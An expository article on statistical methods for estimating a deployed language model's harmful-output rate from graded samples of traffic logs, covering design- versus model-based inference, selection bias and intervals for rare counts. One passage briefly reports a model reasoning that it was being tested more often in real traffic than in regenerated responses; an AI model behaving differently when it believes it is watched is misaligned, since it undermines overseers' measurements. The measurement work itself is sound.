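# Estimating how often a deployed AI model produces harmful outputs: random sampling, fitted models, and what each licenses

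## What design-based and model-based estimates are

A company that deploys a language model usually keeps a log of what people asked and what the model answered. Developers and outside auditors can use this log to estimate the harmful-output rate, which is the share of turns in a stated body of traffic whose response meets a stated definition of harm. A turn is one user message, the conversation before it, and the model's response. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) points out that the conversations have already taken place, so the remaining work is reviewing and grading them. A busy service's log is too large to read carefully in full, so an evaluator grades a small share of the turns and infers the rate in the whole log.

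Statisticians have worked on this problem for about a century, with households, farms and forests in place of conversations, and they justify the inference in two ways. A design-based estimate rests on the random selection alone. Each turn had a known chance of entering the sample, which statisticians call its inclusion probability, and whether a given turn is harmful counts as a fixed fact. A model-based estimate rests on an assumed statistical description of the outcomes, that is, of where failures occur and how often, and the description may be wrong. (The "model" in "model-based" is this statistical description and not the language model.)

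Both approaches start by treating the log for a given week as a finite population of N turns, each with the value 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it is not. The harmful-output rate is the average of these N values, and it has a definite value whether or not anybody computes it.

An estimate of that average can be wrong systematically or by chance. Its bias is the difference between the true rate and the average of the estimates over many repetitions of the procedure. Its variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, and its standard error is the square root of the variance, which is in the same units as the rate. A confidence interval is a range computed from the sample by a rule chosen so that the range contains the true rate in at least a stated share of repetitions, commonly 95%. All four definitions depend on repetition, but what is repeated differs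 between the two approaches.

### Six turns and fifteen samples

Suppose the log holds only six turns and the evaluator can afford to grade two.

| Turn | User messages so far in the conversation | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | no |
| B | 1 | no |
| C | 2 | no |
| D | 2 | yes |
| E | 3 | no |
| F | 3 | yes |

The true rate is 2/6, or 1/3. The evaluator can see the middle column for every turn but the last column only for the graded turns. Gregoire (1998), in *Design-based and model-based inference in survey sampling*, recalls a textbook exercise that fits this case, which involves listing all 15 possible samples of two from a population of six and looking at the estimate each would give.

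Six of the 15 pairs contain neither D nor F, so their sample rate is 0. Eight pairs contain exactly one of them, so their sample rate is 1/2. The pair containing both has a sample rate of 1. The 15 sample rates add up to 5, so their average is 5/15, which is the true rate. The sample rate is therefore unbiased if the evaluator picks the pair at random, with each pair equally likely.

The result holds because every turn belongs to five of the 15 pairs, so each turn has the same inclusion probability of 1/3 and counts equally in the average. It would also hold if A and B were the harmful turns, or if four turns were harmful instead of two. It requires no assumption about why turns fail or whether harmful turns are concentrated in long conversations.

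Unbiasedness is a property of the procedure, so the estimate from any one sample can still be far from the true rate. None of the 15 pairs gives the true rate of 1/3, and the standard error across them is about 0.30, nearly as large as the rate itself.

A confidence interval can rest on the same enumeration. Suppose the evaluator reports that the log holds between 0 and 3 harmful turns if neither graded turn is harmful, between 1 and 5 if one is, and between 3 and 6 if both are. For the log above, this report is false for only one of the 15 possible samples, the pair D and F. The same check for every other possible number of harmful turns, from zero to six, shows that the rule never fails on more than one pair. The evaluator can therefore attach a confidence level of 14/15, about 93%, without knowing anything about the log. The ranges are very wide because two grades carry little information.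 An evaluator who draws D and F will report a false range with no sign that it is false.

### The same six turns with a fitted model

Now suppose the evaluator assumes that the chance of a harmful response is proportional to the number of user messages so far. Under this assumption, the evaluator doesn't need a random draw. The evaluator grades the two longest conversations, E and F, and finds that F is harmful and E is not.

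These two turns contain six user messages and one failure, so the fitted chance of harm is 1/6 per message. The predicted values are 1/6 each for A and B and 1/3 each for C and D, which sum to 1. Adding the one harmful turn already found gives an estimate of 2 harmful turns in six, a rate of 1/3. Royall states the principle behind this calculation in *The Model Based (Prediction) Approach to Finite Population Sampling Theory*: estimating the mean of a finite population means predicting the mean of the values outside the sample.

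The estimate is correct in this example, but it depends on the assumption. If the two harmful turns had been A and B, the evaluator would have graded E and F, found no harm, fitted a chance of zero and reported a rate of zero, with no evidence in the two graded turns that this was wrong.

In this second account, the sample is fixed as E and F, the turns that the evaluator graded, and the outcomes are random. There are 64 ways to mark six turns as harmful or harmless. The assumed model gives each pattern a probability, and the actual log is one of these patterns. The estimate's errors average to zero over the 64 patterns, weighted by their probabilities, so a statistician would call it unbiased too, but in a different sense. Brus's *Design-based, model-based, and model-assisted approach for sampling and inference* explains that the design-based approach considers one population and all the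 samples that could come from it, while the model-based approach considers one sample and all the populations that the model could generate.

The meaning of a 95% interval therefore depends on the approach. Under the design-based reading, if the evaluator repeatedly sampled this same log, 95% of the intervals would contain the log's rate. Under the model-based reading, if the assumed process repeatedly generated new logs and the evaluator graded the same positions in each, 95% of the intervals would contain the rate of the log they were computed from. The model-based reading holds only if the assumed process resembles the real one.

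The two approaches can also estimate different quantities. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, distinguishes the average of the units actually in the population from the mean of the process assumed to have produced them, and notes that an interval for one may not have correct coverage for the other. For a simple average, the two intervals are almost the same when the sample is a small part of a large population. But an evaluator who grades all six turns knows the log's rate exactly, with no design-based uncertainty, and still doesn't know the chance of harm per message, which is the quantity needed for questions about next week's traffic.

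The evaluator gains precision by using a model. If the true chance is 1/6 per message, the typical error of the model-based estimate is about 0.18, compared with 0.30 for the random pair. This comparison is rough, because the first figure averages over imagined logs and the second over samples. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) similarly notes, in work on AI systems, that methods that rely on a model usually have lower variance but may be biased when the model is wrong. Brus advises preferring the design-based approach when validity matters more than efficiency, and the model-based approach when efficiency matters more.

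The choice of turns still matters when inference relies on a statistical model. Once the model has accounted for the visible features, the selection must not depend on the outcome itself. Brus simulated a field of soil measurements and picked points mostly where the values were high, as someone looking for contamination might. A standard prediction method then overestimated the field's mean by 0.48, where the model's mean was 10, even though the method was unbiased on average over all the fields that the model used in the simulation could produce.

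Graders of AI traffic often work under similar conditions. Kawano and colleagues observe that conversations tend to reach a human reviewer because of a complaint, a flag or something that caught the reviewer's eye. They imitated this with PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models in which users rated every response. They sampled responses that the user had rejected at about twice the rate of the others, then computed averages as if every response had been equally likely to be drawn. The bias persisted as they added labels, and their 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. An evaluator could try to model the selection and correct for it, but the labelled turns alone are not enough to confirm that the selection model is correct.

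### How the two approaches arose

In the 1920s statisticians regarded random selection and deliberate ("purposive") selection as more or less equal. The Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had to preserve part of the 1921 census before the original sheets were destroyed. They chose 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the sample matched the whole of Italy on seven characteristics. The sample did match on the averages of those seven, but the agreement on other characteristics was often poor.

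Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, used this case to argue that random and purposive selection were not equal. The paper introduced the confidence interval and required that its error rate hold "whatever the unknown properties of the population". Random selection can meet that requirement. A purposive sample's accuracy depends on hypotheses that, in Neyman's view, only an extensive enquiry could test, and a good result owes much to the investigator's intuition and luck. Neyman recommended stratified random sampling, in which the statistician divides the population into groups and then draws at random within each. In the discussion of the paper, however, the statistician R. A. Fisher accepted randomisation for designing a study but not for analysing its results, according to *Some History of Using Models in Survey Sampling* (Valliant, 2025).

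Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, weighted each sampled unit in inverse proportion to its inclusion probability. De Waal and Scholtus (2023), in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, explain that this mattered because it showed an estimate can be unbiased even when units have unequal inclusion probabilities, provided those probabilities are known and none is zero. An evaluator can therefore sample suspicious turns more heavily than ordinary ones.

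In 1970, Royall challenged the design-based approach by arguing for prediction models in place of selection probabilities. Brewer recalls in *The Third Controversy* that the paper came as a considerable shock to the field because it took up Neyman's questions and reached the opposite answers, including a return to purposive samples. Under a model in which outcomes are proportional to a visible feature, and vary more where the feature is larger, the sample that gives the most precise estimate consists of the units with the largest values of that feature, which is why the evaluator above graded E and F. By 1973 Royall had withdrawn this recommendation, his most extreme, but not the model-based approach.

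The argument for prediction has some force even for a reader who distrusts models. Kott (2002), in *Randomization-Assisted Model-Based Survey Sampling*, points out that the statistician knows which sample was drawn, so it makes little sense to average over samples that weren't. Suppose the random draw produces A and B. The evaluator can see that these are the two shortest conversations in the log, and if harm does rise with length, an estimate of zero is too low. The sample rate does not use this information about length. The argument against prediction is that a model can be wrong without the evaluator noticing, and Valliant cites a 1983 simulation in which a small error in the model led to an important bias.

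Most survey statisticians settled on a compromise, the model-assisted estimate, which a 1992 textbook by Särndal, Swensson and Wretman made standard. It uses predictions to reduce variance, while the random selection still guarantees validity. In outline, the evaluator predicts the outcome of every turn in the log, averages the predictions, and subtracts their average error as measured on the randomly chosen graded turns. The estimate is more precise when the predictions are good, because they leave less error to measure, but even poor predictions do not bias it in a reasonably large sample. In 2023, machine-learning researchers arrived at the same formula, which they called prediction-powered inference. Mozer shows that their basic estimator is identical to one that survey statisticians had published in 1976.

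*Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that the old controversy "disappears" once machine-learning predictions are used within a design-based framework. That seems too strong. Kott accepts much the same estimators but reverses the priorities, basing inference on the model and using randomisation to protect against the model being wrong. Little (2022), in *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm*, goes further and argues for Bayesian models, which start from a probability distribution over the unknown quantities and update it with the data. Little would choose models whose intervals also contain the truth at about the stated rate over repeated samples. Critics of pure design-based inference complain that it does not work in small samples, that its standard interval performs very badly when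 the true proportion is close to 0 or 1, and that it cannot handle errors in the recorded responses.

The complaint about small samples does not hold in the simplest case, since the rule for the six turns is valid with two grades. The other two complaints are more serious for an evaluator of harmful outputs than for most users of surveys, because the rate of harmful responses is normally close to zero and human or automated graders make mistakes.

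### The running example

The calculations from here on use one invented case. A deployed language model handles 10 million turns in a week. Of these, 2,000 have a harmful response, a rate of 20 per 100,000, or 0.02%. The evaluator does not know this rate and wants to estimate it, and can grade 50,000 turns, one for every 200 in the log.

The reasoning from the six-turn example also applies here. If every set of 50,000 turns is equally likely to be drawn, the sample rates average exactly 20 per 100,000 over all possible sets. The difference is that the evaluator sees very few of the harmful turns, on average ten in a random sample of this size, while about 1,990 remain among the 9.95 million turns that nobody grades.

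## Choosing the rate to estimate and the prompts it covers

The 20 per 100,000 in the running example is a share of turns, in one week, under one definition of harm, for the responses the model actually gave. Changing any of these choices gives a different rate for the same service, sometimes ten times higher or lower. The evaluator therefore needs to make them before drawing a sample, and to know which turns the sample can include.

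### Turns, conversations, users and views

Suppose a small service has five users in a week.

| User | Conversations | Turns | Harmful turns | Conversations with a harmful turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| W | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 5 | 30 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 50 | 4 | 2 |

Four of the 50 turns are harmful, a rate of 8%. Two of the ten conversations contain a harmful turn (20%), and two of the five users received one (40%). Converting one of these rates into another requires knowing how the harmful turns cluster. If the four harmful turns had gone to four different users, the rate per turn would still be 8%, but 80% of users would have received one.

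OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives figures for ChatGPT in both forms. These figures count signs of distress in conversations rather than harmful outputs, but the choice of unit has the same effect.

| Sign | Share of weekly active users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thinking or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
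| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users is three to seven times the share of messages. The suicide row probably understates the difference, because its user figure covers only explicit signs while its message figure also covers implicit ones.

An evaluator who wants a rate per user should sample users and grade all their turns, since missing a single harmful turn can change whether a user counts as affected. A sample of turns is a poor substitute. If the 10 million turns in the running example came from 1 million users, the 2,000 harmful ones could have reached 2,000 users with one each (0.2% of users) or 200 users with ten each (0.02%). A sample of 50,000 turns would contain about ten harmful ones in either case, and they would look much the same.

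When a model's outputs are public, many people can read the same response, so the evaluator may care about the share of views that go to harmful outputs. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest measures this. Pinterest divides the day's views of items that break a policy by the day's views of all items. Suppose 2 of 100 posted images are harmful, and the harmful images get 500 views each while the others get 10 each. The rate per image is 2%, but the harmful images account for 1,000 of 1,980 views, or just over half.

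For private chat, the rate is usually measured per turn. In the 2026 OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues drew user turns uniformly from ChatGPT traffic and graded only the response to each.

### The definition of harm and the time window

In January 2026, two teams estimated what share of the images that the chatbot Grok had posted on the social network X were sexualised (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*). The New York Times estimated at least 41%, counting sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated 65%, counting men, women and children, and including people in underwear or swimwear. The gap also reflects different methods. The newspaper ran two AI models over 525,000 images and aimed for a conservative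 figure, while the Center drew a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period.

The threshold for severity can matter even more. Anthropic examined about 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models from one week in December 2025, looking for the potential to disempower users, for instance by distorting their view of reality. It found severe potential for reality distortion in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Milder forms of disempowerment potential appeared in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Moving the threshold changes the rate by a factor of about 20. Evaluators have to write down the definition before grading starts, or they can change the rate without meaning to. Williams and colleagues froze the instructions for the AI models that graded responses, and they describe their rates as outputs of those fixed procedures.

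Rates also change quickly. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that about half of a sample of Grok's images on X from the last week of December showed people in minimal attire. On 13 and 14 January, after X had imposed restrictions, the share was below 10%. In a rate computed over a longer window, busy days count for more because they contribute more turns. Grok posted about 312,000 images in the nine days before the surge and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, so the surge would supply 93% of the images used to compute a rate for all 18 days.

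Ordinary chat traffic varies too. In a typical category of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found more variation within a single model's deployment than between one model and its successor. They caution that changes to the system prompt, the company's standing instructions to the model, confound this comparison.

### Harm that occurred and harm expected

A language model generates text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmful response once and a harmless one the next time. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that a new response to it will be harmful. The rate of harm that occurred is the fraction of logged responses that were harmful, while the rate of expected harm is the average of the prompts' elicitation probabilities.

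If two of four prompts have an elicitation probability of 0.5 and the other two have a probability of zero, the expected rate is 25%. With one response per prompt, the logged rate will be 0%, 25% or 50%, depending on how many of the two risky prompts drew a harmful response.

In a large log, the two rates are usually close. If the elicitation probabilities in the running example add up to 2,000 and the responses are independent, the number of harmful responses in the log will typically be within about 45 of 2,000, or about 2%. In a category with an expected total of four, the typical difference is about two, or half the expected total.

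The harm that occurred is the right target for an incident report or for deciding whom to notify. Expected harm is better for deciding whether to keep a model in service, or for comparing two models on the same prompts, because it averages out the chance variation in one week's responses. Estimating it requires generating new responses to the sampled prompts, which adds some variance.

Regeneration holds the earlier conversation fixed, including the model's replies. It doesn't show how the week's conversations would have gone, since a different answer to one message would have changed what the user wrote next. The test setup also has to match the live service. Williams and colleagues regenerated responses from GPT-5.2 on prompts from that model's own traffic and looked for reasoning in which the model stated that it was being tested. They found it in 0.018% of about 300,000 real responses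 and 0.007% of 300,000 regenerated ones, or roughly 54 cases against 21, which is too large a difference to attribute to chance. Such reasoning is not itself a harm, but a rate of harm could shift in the same way.

### Traffic outside the sampling frame

The sampling frame is the list or log of turns the evaluator can draw from. It rarely covers all the traffic. Providers delete logs after a retention period, some users opt out of having their data analysed, and business customers may not let the provider read their conversations.

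In the OpenAI study, Williams and colleagues used conversations only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats (a mode that keeps no history for the user), employee traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex, and the API, through which other companies' software calls the model. They also excluded conversations with file attachments, because their software could not process them. About 1.3 million conversations remained, and they state that their estimates best represent this filtered set. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) uses a similar frame, limited to consumer plans, and acknowledges that it understates use at work and in education.

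Such gaps matter if the model fails at a different rate on the missing traffic, which we have reason to expect. A user with something to hide may prefer a mode that keeps no history, and a coding agent can do kinds of damage that a chat cannot. In the Grok case, both estimates covered only the chatbot's public account on X. AI Forensics reported that Grok's own website and app could produce images that were far more explicit.

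The evaluator can still bound the overall rate without making assumptions about the missing traffic. Let r be the rate inside the frame and q the rate outside it. If 30% of traffic lies outside the frame, the overall rate is 0.7r + 0.3q. The sample gives no information about q, which can be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall rate lies between 0.7r and 0.7r + 0.3.

If the 10 million turns of the running example make up 70% of the week's traffic, the overall rate is between 14 and 30,014 per 100,000. In practice the evaluator has only an interval for r, and should use its lower limit to calculate the lower end of the bound and its upper limit to calculate the upper end. Grading more turns from inside the frame narrows the interval for r, but the range for the overall rate is always at least 30 percentage points wide.

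The lower end is informative without an assumption about q, but the upper end is not. If the missing traffic produces harmful outputs at no more than ten times the rate inside the frame, the overall rate is at most 74 per 100,000. The evaluator can also work backwards from an overall rate of 100 per 100,000. To reach it, the missing traffic would have to produce harmful outputs at a rate of about 287 per 100,000, or 14 times the rate inside the frame. A reader who knows the products can judge whether that is plausible.

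A random sample of the missing traffic is better than either assumption, even if it is small and the privacy terms allow only automated grading. If the sample showed that q was below 100 per 100,000, the upper end would fall to 44. Auditors with no access to a company's logs sometimes have to use public chat data instead.

### Flags, complaints and red-team finds

Companies also collect many harmful examples without random sampling. Automatic classifiers flag conversations, users complain, and red teams attack the model to expose its failures. None of these collections is a probability sample, because the turns in the log did not each have a known, non-zero chance of being included.

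If a sample consists of the turns that a classifier flags for scoring above some threshold, the other turns have no chance of being selected. The harmful share of the sample measures how often the flag is right, and the sample excludes the harmful turns that the classifier misses.

Users complain only when they notice a harm and object to it. Dobi and colleagues point out that many harms go under-reported and that some users don't report content they were looking for. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with fraud and gets it has no reason to complain. Across Pinterest's policies, the measured prevalence of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

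Red-team prompts may never have occurred in real traffic, and their failure rate depends on the attackers' skill and persistence. Test sets built from hard cases have a similar problem. On one set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI scored a GPT-5 model as 91% compliant with the desired behaviour, but it warns that error rates on such test sets do not represent average traffic. Only 0.05% of ChatGPT messages showed signs of suicidal thinking, so failures in responding to them cannot exceed 0.05% of all responses.

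These collections are useful for discovering new kinds of failure, and they establish a minimum for the rate but not a maximum. If reviewers confirm 300 harmful turns among a week's complaints, the rate in that week's log of 10 million turns is at least 3 per 100,000.

### Why a larger biased sample does not help

Kawano and colleagues quantify the problem in a demonstration on the PRISM data, which contain 68,371 responses that users rated from 1 to 100. Users also chose which responses to continue with. The chosen responses had an average rating of 81.7, compared with 54.1 for the rejected ones. The simulated reviewers saw a chosen response at 0.54 times the rate of a rejected one.

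These figures imply that chosen responses made up about a quarter of each sample but nearly two-fifths of the data. This lowers the average rating by 3 to 4 points. Grading 20% of the responses instead of 5% leaves that shortfall unchanged and only narrows the interval around the wrong value. A model-assisted estimate does not correct the shortfall, because it measures its prediction error on the same unrepresentative responses.

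Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of a sample average:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, and ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between the outcome and being in the sample.

To derive the formula, we give each turn a marker that is 1 if the evaluator graded it and 0 if not. The sample average minus the population average equals the covariance between marker and outcome, divided by f. That covariance is ρ times the product of their standard deviations, and the marker's standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives the formula. It holds however the sample was chosen, as long as the grades are correct.

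Random selection keeps ρ close to zero, with a typical size of 1/√N. With that value, the formula reduces to the ordinary standard error, and the population size drops out. Without random selection, ρ can be larger, and in a large population even a tiny correlation greatly reduces the estimate's accuracy. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for reported Trump votes in a survey on the 2016 US presidential election. With a correlation of that size, a sample of 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be only about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400.

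In the PRISM case, the correlation was about 0.03 when reviewers graded 5% of the responses. By Meng's formula, this gives an error of about 0.13 standard deviations. Averages were estimated separately for 63 categories of about 1,085 responses each. At 5%, a category gets 54 grades and the standard error is also about 0.13 standard deviations, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the true average about 84% of the time. At 20%, the standard error falls by half but that error does not, so the interval would contain the true average less than half the time.

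Rare outcomes make the problem harder to see. Suppose that in the running example harmful turns are twice as likely as others to be graded. The estimate is then about 40 per 100,000, double the true value of 20, although the correlation ρ between harm and selection is only 0.001. With 50,000 grades, the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 22 to 58 per 100,000, which just misses the true value. With 500,000 grades, it runs from about 35 to 45. In both cases the estimate is about as accurate as one from 5,000 randomly chosen turns. The extra grades don't reduce the error because, as long as harmful turns remain twice as likely to be graded, ρ rises with f and cancels the fall in √((1 − f)/f). They only narrow the interval around the wrong value, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

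Growth in traffic has a similar effect. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) shows that if the sampled share and the correlation stay the same, the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the sample size. If a service kept reviewing 1% of its traffic, selected in the same biased way, this error would double when traffic quadrupled.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), which defends a very large COVID-19 survey, partly answers the case against large non-random samples. It argues that Meng's correlation covers only sampling bias and does not settle whether a survey is fit for tracking trends. Complaints can likewise reveal a sudden rise in some kind of harm, provided that users have not become more willing to complain, but they remain a poor guide to how often that harm occurs.

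### What a model of the selection would have to assume

An evaluator who has only a biased sample can try to model how the turns got into it. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, warn that comparisons between subgroups may be invalid under selection bias unless the evaluator makes explicit assumptions about how the bias arises. Chen, Li and Wu (2018), in *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*, set out three standard assumptions. Among turns with the same recorded features, selection must be unrelated to the outcome. Every turn must have some chance of selection. Once the features are accounted for, selecting one turn must not affect whether another is selected.

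Complaints are likely to violate all of these. Harm is often the reason for the complaint, so of two turns with the same topic and length, the harmful one is more likely to be in the sample. Some users never complain. One widely shared incident can bring hundreds of similar reports.

If the assumptions hold, *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways to correct the estimate. The evaluator can model each turn's chance of selection and weight the graded turns by the inverse of that chance, or model the chance of harm and predict it for the ungraded turns. "Doubly robust" methods combine the two and work if either fitted model is right. They still require selection to be unrelated to harm among turns with the same features.

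A full log records features such as topic and length for every turn, graded or not, which gives an evaluator an advantage over a pollster. Chen and colleagues needed a separate random survey to get this kind of information. But the log doesn't show which ungraded turns were harmful, so the evaluator cannot check whether the recorded features are sufficient.

In the PRISM demonstration, selection depended only on whether the user had chosen the response. An evaluator who had recorded that choice could remove the bias by giving chosen responses 1/0.54 times the weight of the others, but one who had only an AI judge's predicted ratings could not. The judge's scores for chosen and rejected responses differed by about 5 points, while the users' own ratings differed by about 28.

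## Estimating the rate from a simple random sample

Once the evaluator has defined harm and has a complete log, the simplest design is a simple random sample, in which every set of n turns is equally likely to be selected.

### Drawing and grading the sample

The evaluator first saves a fixed copy of the log and gives every turn a random number between 0 and 1, using a generator started from a recorded seed. The 50,000 turns with the smallest numbers form the sample. The numbers must not depend on what the turns contain. If a program computed them from the message text, for instance, all copies of a common message would get the same number and be included or excluded together, and the error formula below would be wrong.

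Pinterest's measurement system works in a similar way. According to Dobi and colleagues, the software gives each item a random key as it reads the day's log and keeps only the items with the smallest keys so far, which avoids holding the whole log in memory. It also stores the cut-off key, which an auditor can later use to approximate each item's chance of selection. Pinterest adjusts the keys to favour risky items, so the sample must then be weighted. The company has risk scores for its items but never uses them as labels.

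Graders of a language model's responses should see only the conversation and the response. If they know that a user complained about a response, they may judge it more harshly than an identical response without a complaint.

The evaluator also needs to grade every turn in the sample. Suppose users delete 500 of the 50,000 sampled turns before grading. If all 500 were harmful, including them would add 1,000 per 100,000 to the estimate, which is 50 times the true rate in the running example. The evaluator should report how many grades are missing and not draw replacements without saying so. Anyone with access to the frozen log and the seed can redraw the sample and check it.

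### The estimator and its standard error

Let Yᵢ be 1 if turn i has a harmful response and 0 if not, and let πᵢ be the turn's inclusion probability. The selection indicator Iᵢ is 1 if the draw picks turn i and 0 if it doesn't. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator divides each sampled outcome by its inclusion probability, adds up the results and divides by the size of the log:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ IᵢYᵢ/πᵢ

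The sum runs over all N turns, but the ungraded ones contribute zero. Only the indicators are random, and the average value of Iᵢ over all possible samples is πᵢ. So the average of the estimate is

(1/N) × Σ (average of Iᵢ) × Yᵢ/πᵢ

= (1/N) × Σ πᵢYᵢ/πᵢ

= (1/N) × Σ Yᵢ, which is the true rate.

In a simple random sample, every πᵢ equals n/N, and the estimator reduces to the harmful share of the graded turns.

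The variance also follows from the indicators. Each has variance π(1 − π), with π = n/N. Any two have a small negative covariance, because one turn's place in the sample is a place that another can't take. The N indicators always add up to n, so the variance of their sum is zero, which fixes the covariance at −π(1 − π)/(N − 1). If D turns in the log are harmful, adding up the variances and covariances of their D indicators and dividing by n² gives

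variance = (1 − n/N) × S²/n, where S² = D(N − D)/(N(N − 1)).

*Variance Estimation Under Local Pivotal Methods* (2026) gives the same formula for outcomes of any kind, with S² as the variance of the outcomes in the population. For a small rate p in a large log, S² is almost equal to p. The formula gives a standard error of 0.298 for the six-turn log, which matches the figure from listing all 15 samples.

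In the running example, p is 0.0002 and n is 50,000, so the standard error is 6.3 per 100,000, or about 32% of the true rate. About 97% of samples contain between 4 and 17 harmful turns, so the estimate usually falls between 8 and 34 per 100,000.

The size of the log hardly affects the standard error, because it enters the formula only through the factor 1 − n/N, which is 0.995 here. A log of 10 billion turns with the same rate would give the same standard error to one decimal place.

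### How many turns to grade

For rare harms, the relative error (the standard error divided by the rate) is roughly one over the square root of the expected number of harmful turns in the sample. Ten harmful turns give a relative error of 32%, and 100 give 10%. The sample size required for a given relative error is therefore inversely proportional to the rate.

| True rate | Turns for a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful turn | Turns for a relative error of 32% | Turns for a relative error of 10% |
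|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 million | 10 million |

These figures leave out the factor 1 − n/N, which matters only when the sample is a large part of the log. Including it for a log of 10 million turns reduces the last entry to 5 million.

Detecting a change in the rate takes more grading than detecting a harm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if one model fails 1% of the time and another fails half as often, an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The number needed also rises as the rate falls. To detect a drop from 20 to 10 per 100,000 between two weeks, the evaluator would have to grade about 185,000 turns from each week.

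### Intervals for small counts

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which assumes that the estimates follow a normal distribution. The evaluator estimates the standard error from the same sample as the rate. A sample that happens to contain few harmful turns gives both a low estimate and a small standard error, so the interval is too low and too narrow. Gregoire describes this pattern for populations in which a few units have large values. In the running example, the normal interval lies entirely below the true rate in about 7% of samples and entirely above it in less than 1%.

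Three other intervals handle small counts better:

- The exact binomial interval, also called Clopper-Pearson, excludes a rate only if a count as extreme as the observed one, in the same direction, would have a probability below 2.5% at that rate.
- The Wilson interval contains every rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error calculated from the candidate rate and not from the sample.
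- The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a prior distribution equivalent to half a harmful turn and half a harmless one, updates it with the x harmful turns found among n, and takes the middle 95% of the result, a beta distribution with parameters x + ½ and n − x + ½. If x is zero, the lower end is set to zero.

The table compares them for 50,000 graded turns, in harmful turns per 100,000. The last row gives the share of samples from the running example whose interval contains the true rate of 20.

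| Harmful turns found | Normal | Exact | Wilson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 7.4 | 0 to 7.7 | 0 to 5.0 |
| 3 | −0.8 to 12.8 | 1.2 to 17.5 | 2.0 to 17.6 | 1.7 to 16.0 |
| 10 | 7.6 to 32.4 | 9.6 to 36.8 | 10.9 to 36.8 | 10.3 to 35.5 |
| Coverage | 93% | 98% | 96% | 94% |

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such intervals on simulated benchmarks with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, since the exact interval is usually wider than necessary.

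Their title warns against normal intervals "with fewer than a few hundred datapoints", but that threshold doesn't apply to rare harms. Here the normal interval does about as badly with 50,000 data points as it did with 100 in their paper, because only about ten of the 50,000 are harmful.

The exact interval seems the better choice for supporting a claim that harm is rare. It is wider than the Jeffreys interval, but its upper end falls below the true rate in at most 2.5% of samples, whatever that rate is. The Jeffreys interval has no such guarantee. If the true rate were 5.2 per 100,000, about 7% of samples would contain no harmful turn, and the Jeffreys interval for each of those samples would end at 5.0, below the true rate.

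Like the rule for the six turns, the exact interval doesn't require a model of the harm. Its binomial formula treats the log as infinite, which is a close approximation when the sample is a small fraction of the log. All of these intervals account only for sampling error and assume that the grades are correct.

Some analyses need a single estimate that is never zero. Williams and colleagues divide one rate by another, which fails if a category has no harmful turns. They therefore estimate each rate as (x + ½)/(n + 1), the mean of the Jeffreys distribution, where x is the number of harmful turns in a sample of n. For a sample of 50,000 with no harmful turns, this gives 1 per 100,000.

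### What a sample with no harmful turns shows

If the true rate is p, the chance that n random turns are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996. An evaluator who finds no harmful turns can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. This is the rule of three. (The exact interval in the table ends at 7.4 and not at 6 because it allows 2.5% for error on each side.)

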